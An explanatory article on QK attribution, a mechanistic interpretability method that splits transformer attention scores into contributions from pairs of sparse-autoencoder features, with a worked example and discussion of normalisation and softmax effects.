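# Explaining attention in transformers through query and key features

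## Attention heads, features and the gap in attribution graphs

QK attribution is a technique for explaining why a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, attends to one part of its input rather than another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. A transformer selects which earlier words to read from by comparing two vectors, the query (Q) and the key (K), and QK attribution splits that comparison into contributions from pairs of concepts that a person can name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) combined the technique with attribution graphs, an existing method that did not explain attention.

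### Inside one attention head

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and the network's layers then update the vector at each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

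A transformer alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Only the attention layers move information between positions. The MLP layers process each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number per token in the vocabulary. The token with the largest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

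An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, each adding its own output to the stream. Take one head. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the position where the head is collecting information, and $x_j$ the stream at a position it might collect from, which is either an earlier position or $i$ itself. The head then does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies each $x_j$ by another to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
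2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension, which gives the attention score $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
3. It passes the scores through a softmax, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}$, where $m$ runs over all the positions available. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one. They are the attention pattern.
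4. It computes a value for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

An attention head's queries, keys and values typically have 64 or 128 dimensions each, according to Elhage and colleagues, while the residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Each head therefore reads only a small part of the information in the stream.

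Queries and keys are intermediate results that can be eliminated by substituting their definitions. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and the output becomes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The four matrices therefore act only in two pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

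Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment to show that the two circuits can be separated. The model is run once, and every head's attention pattern is recorded. It is then run again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern, whatever its queries and keys would have produced. In a model built only from attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because forming the patterns is the only nonlinear step and the patterns are now fixed. They call this freezing the attention patterns. The method is very convenient, and most of what follows is about its drawbacks.

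### Features, and the networks that find them

A residual stream vector is a list of unlabeled numbers. Individual neurons in the MLP layers are also hard to interpret, since a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers commonly suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept across many neurons.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents something a person can name. Each feature has its own activation, a number that measures how strongly that thing is present at a given position. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe a feature in the small model GPT-2. The word fragments that activate it most strongly include "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and they interpret it as a feature for European surnames,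 mainly Polish ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find such directions. It rewrites an activation vector as

$$x = \sum_f a_f\, d_f + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ its activation, $b$ a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that only a few of the many available features are active on any token. The leftover $\varepsilon$ is the error term. It is part of what the real model computes with, and nobody can read it.

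A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. An SAE reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has two vectors, an encoder vector that determines how strongly it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. A transcoder's features are about as interpretable as an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

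Transcoders make the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate. When two transcoder features are at the same position, the lower-layer feature's direct contribution to the higher one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the higher feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. With SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP, no such fixed number exists, because the MLP's response to one feature changes with everything else in its input. A researcher could find that a Polish-surname feature drives some later feature on one prompt without knowing whether it does so on the next.

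### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built on this work with a method for whole prompts. They trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. On a test set that excluded the easiest predictions, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

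So they make a local correction for each prompt, adding the error terms back in and holding the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model produced on that prompt. This makes the outputs match exactly, though, as they point out, it does not guarantee that the mechanisms match.

The attribution graph shows how this corrected model processes a prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the output logits. The weight of an edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation times the strength of all the linear paths between them. The weights of the edges coming into a feature sum exactly to its input before the activation threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back through them. In one request for malware, written in scrambled spelling,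 nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

That additive bookkeeping requires every path between two features to be linear, and attention spoils this in two places. The score multiplies a query by a key, both of which depend on features, and the softmax then makes the weight on each position depend on the scores at all the others. Freezing the pattern removes both difficulties at once. With $A_{ij}$ fixed, the influence that a source feature at position $j$ has through one head on a target feature at position $i$ is

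$$a_{\text{source}} \cdot A_{ij} \cdot \left(e_{\text{target}}^\top W_O W_V\, d_{\text{source}}\right),$$

where $d$ is a decoder vector and $e$ an encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues had treated attention the same way in 2024. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not appear in the formula at all; their whole effect is hidden in the constant $A_{ij}$. Ameisen and colleagues are candid about this. Their graphs capture the OV circuits and ignore the QK circuits.

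The tests that Ameisen and colleagues ran on the graphs also miss effects that work by changing attention patterns. An edge is a claim about cause and effect, which can be checked by intervening on the model. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation and observing what changes downstream. Ablation means removing a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct and the ones digit became wrong, which is roughly what the graph predicts. But these experiments also held attention patterns at their undisturbed values, so a feature that only directed attention would appear to have no effect in either the graph or the test.

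They suspect they saw one such case. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence on that answer in the graph. They guess that the word acts mainly on the attention patterns.

### An answer that explains nothing

The clearest example of the problem involves induction, where a model continues a repeated sequence by attending to what followed its earlier occurrence. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token straight to the "Sally" logit at the end. In other words, the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

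This is true but explains almost nothing, and Kamath and colleagues call it "not a useful explanation". The graph would look the same whether the model attended to "Sally" because it is a name or because "Aunt" comes before it. These are different mechanisms that would behave differently on other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might count as a regression from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, who explained how very small models perform induction. In two-layer attention-only models, they found what they named induction heads, whose keys carry information about the preceding token. A query for the current token therefore matches the position just after that token's previous occurrence.

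In the "Aunt Sally" example, a knowledgeable reader can at least guess the missing part. The gap is more serious for multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because it is built with attention frozen. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues observe in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from Anthropic, that in such questions all the interesting logic goes into choosing which answer to attend to.

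These graphs omit two facts. The first is which heads carried the influence. An edge between features at different positions adds up the contributions of every head that links them, including chains in which one head passes information to another in a later layer, so it doesn't show how much each head or chain contributed. *Circuit Tracing* gives no head-by-head breakdown, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does in one case, where accounting for 80% of an attribution took more than forty heads in a model with ordinary attention and five in a model with extra training to make its attention sparse.

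The other missing fact is why those heads attended where they did. Neither fact is much use alone. Knowing why a head attended to a position helps explain the answer only if that head contributed to it, and a list of the contributing heads doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

Attention patterns are easy to record, but they don't fill the gap, because a pattern shows that a head put most of its weight on "Sally" without explaining why. Each weight comes from a dot product, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that this single number conceals how the two tokens interacted. Patterns can also mislead about importance. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to some default token when nothing matches, and that the value vector there tends to be small, so a large weight may have little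 effect on the head's output. Patterns also don't show how heads depend on each other. An induction head relies on another head, one layer down, that attends to the previous token, but the induction head's own pattern doesn't reveal this.

Finding better features for the outputs of attention layers is also not enough. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs and added them to attribution graphs, which located the attention steps at particular layers and positions. They found this moderately useful, though less so than they had expected. They also found that it did not help explain how attention patterns form, which they call the core remaining problem.

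This gap has remained open in much later work. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], still stores the attention probabilities as constants and leaves their causes to future research. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* treats explaining why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding a circuit, and looks for the explanation in low-dimensional signals inside the model, without using a replacement model.

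Kamath and colleagues keep the attribution graphs and try to add both missing facts. For the first, they record how much each head contributes to each edge. For the second, they work with the attention score instead of the attention pattern. The score is computed before the softmax, so they can multiply it out into terms that each involve a pair of features.

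## Writing an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

Let $M$ stand for the QK circuit together with its scaling factor. The attention score for the residual stream vectors $x_i$ (at the query position) and $x_j$ (at the key position) is then

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each vector, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ multiplies out to $ac+ad+bc+bd$. QK attribution expands the score in this way, using parts that a person can mostly interpret.

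### The nine kinds of term

Kamath and colleagues take the parts from SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. The SAE for the layer in question rewrites both vectors with the same dictionary of features:

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f^{(i)} d_f + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g a_g^{(j)} d_g + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

The bias $b$ is the same at both positions, while the activations and the errors differ. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term:

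| | Key feature $g$ | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query feature $f$** | $a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)}\, d_f^\top M d_g$ | $a_f^{(i)}\, d_f^\top M b$ | $a_f^{(i)}\, d_f^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |
| **Query bias** | $a_g^{(j)}\, b^\top M d_g$ | $b^\top M b$ | $b^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |
| **Query error** | $a_g^{(j)}\, \varepsilon_i^\top M d_g$ | $\varepsilon_i^\top M b$ | $\varepsilon_i^\top M \varepsilon_j$ |

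The feature-feature term in the top left corner explains the most. It multiplies the activation of a feature on the query token, the activation of a feature on the key token, and $d_f^\top M d_g$, the pair's virtual weight in this head. The activations change from prompt to prompt, but the virtual weight depends only on the trained model and the SAE, at least before normalisation is taken into account. If the virtual weight is negative, the pair lowers the attention score. The weight also depends on which feature is on which side, because $M$ is not symmetric. For example, a head can have a large weight for "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side, and none for the reverse.

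A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, interprets an SAE's decoder bias as the average residual stream. On that reading, the term pairing the query bias with a key feature measures how much the head favours tokens with that feature, regardless of the query token. A term with the key bias has the same value at every key position (normalisation aside), so it can't make the head favour one token over another.

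Five of the nine kinds of term contain a reconstruction error, which nobody can label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, omit these terms and write out the other four kinds. The remaining terms add up to the score that the SAE's reconstruction would produce, which is not quite the score the model computed.

### A worked example

Suppose a story mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and a man called Bob, and stops after a second "Aunt Mary". One attention head compares the query at the final "Mary" with the keys at three earlier tokens. All the numbers in this example are invented.

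On the query side, "current token is Mary" has an activation of 2 and "expects an aunt's name" has an activation of 1. The token "Sue" has three active features, "token after Mary", "aunt's name" and "any name", each with an activation of 1. "Bob" has only "any name", also at 1, and the third token has none of these features. Three virtual weights are nonzero, and all errors are zero.

| Query side and key side | Weight | "Sue" | "Bob" | Third token |
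|---|---|---|---|---|
| "current token is Mary" with "token after Mary" | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "expects an aunt's name" with "aunt's name" | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query bias with "any name" | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **3.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

The score for "Bob" comes entirely from the query bias. The bias adds the same 0.5 to the score for "Sue", so it explains why names score higher than other words but not why "Sue" scores higher than "Bob". All of that difference comes from the other two pairs.

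We can also use the decomposition to predict what the head would do on other prompts, which we can't do from an attention pattern alone. If the story mentioned another aunt, Carol, whose name did not follow "Mary", the token "Carol" would score 1.5. If Mary Sue were a neighbour and neither aunt feature were active, "Sue" would still score 2.5. These predictions assume that nothing else about the two vectors changes, but in a real model something else usually would.

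### Reading a list of thousands

Real lists are much longer. With 50 active features, a bias and an error on each side, the score for one head and one pair of positions has 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Of these, 2,500 pair a query feature with a key feature, 200 pair a feature with a bias or an error, and 4 involve no feature. Some dictionaries produce far more terms. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports about 1,000 active features at each position in a small model of the board game Othello, which makes roughly a million pairs per score.

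Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by absolute value, so strong negative terms also appear near the top. Each line shows the query-side component next to the key-side component, with a description of each feature.

The largest terms in such a list may not account for most of the score. If 2,700 small terms contributed 0.001 each, they would add 2.7 in total, more than any single term in the example. Similarly, when He and colleagues traced what a head's output contributed to a later feature, the top three contributors made up only a small part of that feature's activation, though most of the others had the same or nearly the same meaning. In a case like that, it makes sense to group similar features, but someone has to decide which ones belong together.

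A shorter list comes from summing over one side. Adding up everything on the query side leaves one number for each key-side component. For a key feature $g$ it is

$$C_g = a_g^{(j)}\; x_i^\top M d_g .$$

Leaving the query vector unsplit reduces the number of calculations from 2,704 to 52, and the 52 numbers still add up to the score. For "Sue", the contributions are 2 from "token after Mary", 1 from "aunt's name" and 0.5 from "any name".

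The short list doesn't show which query features each key feature was paired with. It shows that "token after Mary" mattered, but not that it mattered because the query token was "Mary". A key feature that gets +3 from one query feature and −3 from another has a total of zero, so it drops off the short list even though both of its pairs were near the top of the long one.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* reduces the number of pairs differently, by multiplying the table of virtual weights by a trained mask. The mask removes pairs that have little effect on the reconstructed attention pattern, so the sum of the remaining terms only approximates the original score.

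### How many matches a head makes at once

The contributions to one score form a matrix, with a row for each query-side component and a column for each key-side component. In the example, the rows for "current token is Mary" and "expects an aunt's name" and the columns for "token after Mary" and "aunt's name" give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 2. If its rank were 1, every row would be a multiple of the same row, and the head would in effect compare just one weighted sum of query features with one weighted sum of key features.

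The cross terms distinguish these two cases. A two-by-two matrix has rank below 2 only if the product of its diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. With 2 and 1 on the diagonal, the cross terms would have to multiply to 2 for the matrix to have rank 1. The feature "current token is Mary" would then affect the score of every aunt's name, including Carol's. With the cross terms at zero, the head makes two separate matches and adds the results. The query bias and "any name" would add a third row and a third column, and bring the rank to 3.

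The example simplifies a real case in which Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. In their version, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the QK attributions, "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the query side interact with features of the same kind on the key side. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms and conclude that the rank is at least 2. They add that this description still leaves out a lot, because several other kinds of pair contribute independently, including the query bias with general name features.

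So a description of the form "this head matches X with Y" can be true of a head and still miss half of what produced the score. Small nonzero cross terms raise the exact rank, so it is less informative than the number of independent patterns that account for most of the score. $M$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, the head's dimension, so a table of virtual weights for tens of thousands of features can't have a higher rank than that, and training cannot set each pair's weight separately.

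### Normalisation

The algebra so far assumes that the head multiplies the residual stream directly by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Most transformers normalise the stream first. A common version, layer normalisation, computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear steps. Dividing by $\sigma(x)$ is not, because it depends on every feature at that position at once.

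He and colleagues solve this by treating $\sigma$ as a constant, fixed at the value it had on the prompt. Every feature direction at position $i$ then goes through the same linear map,

$$\tilde{d}_f = \gamma \odot \frac{d_f - \bar{d}_f}{\sigma_i},$$

and so do the bias and the error. Kamath and colleagues likewise transform the feature vectors before multiplying out, and fold $\beta$ into the bias term. The nine kinds of term survive with these new vectors in place of the old ones, and they still sum to the score, since $\sigma_i$ is the number that the model actually divided by. Attribution graphs rely on the same device, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) implements by stopping gradients at the normalisation terms.

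Treating $\sigma$ as a constant hides a feature's effect on it. If removing one key-side feature lowered $\sigma_j$ from 10 to 9, every remaining term at that position (apart from those that come from $\beta$) would grow by a ninth. A feature's term is therefore its share of the score as computed, not the amount the score would change without it. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, warn that holding a factor constant explains little unless that factor barely varies or has its own explanation.

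Freezing also ties the virtual weights to the prompt, because they now contain $1/(\sigma_i \sigma_j)$. Liu and Deng want weights that don't depend on a prompt, so they normalise each feature's direction separately, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They compared the resulting feature rankings with rankings computed without normalisation, across 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The average rank correlation at each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys. This suggests that the choice between the two shortcuts makes little difference to the rankings, but not that either one matches the model's real normalisation. They did not measure that because it would have meant running the model over a corpus.

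*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) measures the error from a similar approximation. It replaces the true keys of first-layer heads with approximate keys that have separate parts for position and content. The resulting attention patterns typically placed about 5% of the attention on different tokens than the true patterns did.

Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, normalise again inside the head, after the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, explain the reason: queries and keys can grow longer during training until the scores become so large that training is unstable. QK normalisation divides each query by a measure of its length,

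$$\hat{q}_i = g \odot \frac{q_i}{r_i}, \qquad r_i = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert q_i \rVert^2}{d_{\text{head}}} + \delta},$$

with a learned vector $g$ and a small constant $\delta$, and does the same to each key with its own learned vector. The remedy is the same as before. With $r_i$ and $r_j$ fixed at their values on the prompt, the score is again bilinear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top G\, W_K x_j}{r_i\, r_j \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

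where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors after the first normalisation and $G$ is a diagonal matrix that combines the two learned vectors.

Freezing the factor leaves out more here than in layer normalisation, because the factor rescales the vectors that the head compares. For example, ignoring $G$ and $\delta$, suppose a key points along the query with length 3, and a new feature adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the query. The feature's own term is zero, but it raises the key's length from 3 to 5, which lowers the score to 60% of its previous value.

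In a head without QK normalisation, that feature would not affect the score, and a longer key would make the terms larger. Models use the information in those lengths. Tao and colleagues shuffled the lengths of the keys between sequences in trained 190-million-parameter models, keeping the keys' directions. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK normalisation, which had already removed most of the differences in length.

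*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* notes that many models also depart from the plain formula by adding constants to their queries and keys, which can be included in the bias terms. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which need separate treatment because they make the matrix between the two vectors depend on the distance between the tokens.

### What is exact and what is chosen

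With the errors included and the normalisation factors fixed, the terms sum exactly to the score, however the two vectors are split. An SAE with random directions would also give an exact sum, as long as the error term included the remainder. So would an SAE with no active features and no bias, where the only term would pair the two errors. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the features are the right ones, or that the model computes with them.

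In the worked example, a different SAE could change the rank of the matrix without any change to the model or the score. Suppose that another SAE had learned one feature, "aunt's name after Mary", in place of "token after Mary" and "aunt's name", with a direction equal to the sum of their two directions. On "Sue" it would be active at 1. Its term with "current token is Mary" would be 2 and its term with "expects an aunt's name" would be 1, so the score would still be 3.5. But both matches would now be in a single column, so the rank couldn't be above 1, and the matrix for "Sue" would no longer show two independent matches. Other tokens would still show that the matches are independent, since "Carol" would match only "expects an aunt's name" on the query side.

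Components can also come from methods other than SAEs. Lee and colleagues, for instance, isolate them by contrasting how queries and keys vary together when a feature is present and when it is absent. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses both the activations and the QK matrices to pick out its signals. Once the vectors are split, the multiplication is the same in each case. Judging whether the labels are credible requires examining the components and running experiments on the model.

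### From Othello-GPT to Claude 3.5 Haiku

A February 2024 paper by He and colleagues set out this expansion. Their model, a version of Othello-GPT with 1.2 million parameters and six layers, predicts legal moves in Othello from the moves so far. They trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer instead of on the residual stream. They argue that separate dictionaries for the stream at each depth describe it in different terms, which makes it hard to trace a feature from one layer to the next. This is less of a problem for a single attention score, because both vectors come from the same layer and one dictionary covers them.

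Their example is a head in the second attention layer that attends to the opponent's moves. They took one large score, from move 14 back to move 13, and listed the pairs that contributed most. The key side had the position embedding and two features, all of which indicated a move by White. The query side had the position embedding and a feature that indicated a move by Black. They conclude that the head matches the colours of the two moves.

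Othello was a favourable setting because it has a small vocabulary and rules that anyone can check. The dictionaries also reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, so leaving out the error terms made little difference. However, the dictionaries were not very sparse. In some later layers, the number of active features approached the model's 128 dimensions, which makes it harder to get a short, readable list of pairs. He and colleagues did not intervene on the pairs they found, and they limit their claims to particular inputs. They also note that explaining single scores leaves out the softmax, which makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

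In May 2024, Ge and colleagues extended the method to language using GPT-2 Small. They included the SAE errors in the residual stream and noted that a feature pair's weight stays the same across inputs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used their procedure to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues applied this expansion to a commercial model, acknowledging that earlier work had used the same strategy. They kept the bias and error terms in the sum and tested some of the resulting explanations by steering the features involved. They also connected the expansion to attribution graphs, so that a researcher can start from an answer and look up the attention scores that mattered for it.

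Anthropic has since built the expansion into a viewer for attention heads, introduced in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's published code, *headvis*, shows the inputs on which a head is most active and can also split a single attention link into the feature pairs that contribute to it.

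## From scores to attention: competition between positions and the effect of distance

In the worked example, the head's scores for "Sue", "Bob" and the third token were 3.5, 0.5 and 0, and the feature pairs account for all three exactly. But the head averages the values using the softmax weights, not these scores. If these three tokens are the only positions available, the weight on "Sue" is

$$A_{\text{Sue}} = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}} = 0.926,$$

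with 0.046 on "Bob" and 0.028 on the third token. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain these weights. To explain why a head attended to one position, they point out, a researcher may also need to know why it didn't attend to the others.

### Contributions that do not add up

The match between "current token is Mary" and "token after Mary" (the Mary pair) adds 2 to the score, and the match between the two aunt features (the aunt pair) adds 1. An obvious way to measure the importance of these pairs is to remove them and recompute the softmax.

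| Removed | Score for "Sue" | Attention to "Sue" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 0.926 | |
| Mary pair | 1.5 | 0.629 | 0.297 |
| Aunt pair | 2.5 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
| Both pairs | 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.542 |

Removing each pair separately lowers the attention weight by a total of 0.402, well below the 0.542 lost when both are removed together. The score is a sum, so the aunt pair always adds 1 to it, but how much attention the pair adds depends on which other pairs are present. It adds 0.245 without the Mary pair and only 0.105 with it. This difference is due to saturation. An attention weight can't exceed 1, and as it gets close to 1, each further unit of score adds less.

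Saturation can make important pairs look irrelevant. Suppose the Mary pair and the aunt pair each contributed 6. "Sue" would then score 12.5 and receive almost all the attention. Removing either pair alone would leave a score of 6.5 and a weight of 0.996, so a researcher who removed the pairs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would reduce the weight to 0.384.

### Terms that change nothing

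The opposite mistake is to treat a large term as important when it has no effect on attention. Suppose the query token has another feature, whose term with the key bias is 5. The key bias is the same at every position, so this adds 5 to every score, giving 8.5, 5.5 and 5. The new term is the largest one for all three tokens. But the factor $e^5$ appears in the softmax numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and "Sue" still gets 0.926.

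The remedy comes from dividing one weight by another. Two weights in the same row have the same denominator, so

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}.$$

The right-hand side is a difference between two bilinear expressions with the same query, $x_i^\top M (x_j - x_k)$, and it multiplies out into feature pairs just as a single score does:

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \sum_{f,g} a_f^{(i)} \left(a_g^{(j)} - a_g^{(k)}\right) d_f^\top M d_g + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

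This sum explains why the head attended more to position $j$ than to position $k$. A key feature that is equally active at both positions cancels. The key bias also cancels, which leaves six of the nine kinds of term. With normalisation, these terms cancel exactly only when the two positions have the same normalisation factor. Otherwise a little of the key bias remains.

The 0.5 from the query bias therefore cancels when we compare "Sue" with "Bob" but affects the comparison with the third token. So a contribution to attention is always relative to some alternative, which the researcher has to choose.

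Comparing "Sue" with all the alternatives together partly repairs the addition as well. The log-odds of a position are

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}} = s_{ij} - \log\sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_{ik}}.$$

Removing the Mary pair lowers this number by exactly 2, removing the aunt pair lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. The effects add up because neither pair changes the scores of the other two tokens. A pair that also changes another token's score, such as the query bias with "any name", changes the last term too, so its effect again depends on the rest of the row.

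*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates out the harmless terms in advance. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. The paper's main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The paper first computes the average activation at each position in the sequence, then trains the crosscoder only on departures from that average. Each query and each key therefore has an average part and a specific part, so the score has four terms.

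| | Average key | Specific key |
|---|---|---|
| **Average query** | Which positions the head favours, whatever the text | Which tokens attract attention, whatever the query token |
| **Specific query** | How much this query token raises the scores | Which query features match which key features |

The term in the bottom left is the counterpart of the added 5. The paper reports that this term is usually nearly uniform across positions in practice, so it cancels in the softmax. Most of the interesting structure is in the bottom right, where the expansion into feature pairs applies as before. In an example text, one query feature and one key feature interacted far more strongly than any other pair at the two positions examined. The paper presents this as partial progress on attention, and a few plotted examples don't establish how often the pattern holds.

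### Inhibition and priority

Feature pairs with negative terms are hard to interpret from the list for a single position. Suppose the story also contains the name "Jack", which gets 3.5 from positive terms and loses 3 to one negative pair. Its score is 0.5, and "Sue" gets 0.885 of the attention. Without the negative pair, "Jack" would tie with "Sue" and the attention to "Sue" would fall to 0.481, a larger drop than removing the Mary pair from "Sue" caused in the first table. But the negative pair does not appear in the list for "Sue", because it is part of the score for "Jack".

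Kamath and colleagues have the lists for all positions, including the negative terms. In July 2025, however, they had no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that matter, so they had to inspect the lists by hand.

Indirect object identification, a well-studied task, shows inhibition in a real model. The model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier circuit research on GPT-2 Small found that certain heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to a name and copy it, while other heads send them a signal to avoid the repeated name.

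In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) broke the name movers' attention scores into feature pairs. They built the features from three attributes of each prompt that they chose in advance, rather than using an SAE. The attributes were the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two names first appear. The feature for a particular value, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average query or key over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. They computed these features from 20,000 prompts and checked them on another 5,000.

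For one name mover, head 0 in layer 10, nearly all the interactions were close to zero, but three kinds stood out. The repeated name in the query interacted negatively with the same name in the key, lowering the score there, as earlier research would predict. The order of the names interacted at both positions. Unexpectedly, the other name, which is the correct answer, also had a negative interaction. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this head inhibits both names and relies on their order to tell them apart. Two name movers in layer 9 did not inhibit the correct name. They write it into the residual stream at the last token, and the layer-10 head's query reads it from there.

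The score for "Mary" alone would suggest that this head works against the right answer. Comparing it with the score for "John" corrects that impression, because each name receives its own penalty and the order determines which one scores higher. Makelov and colleagues mention that their expansion also applies to the difference between two scores, but only as a possible variant. Their results are for hand-defined features on prompts from three templates, and they found that other ways of computing the features gave less sparse and less interpretable patterns.

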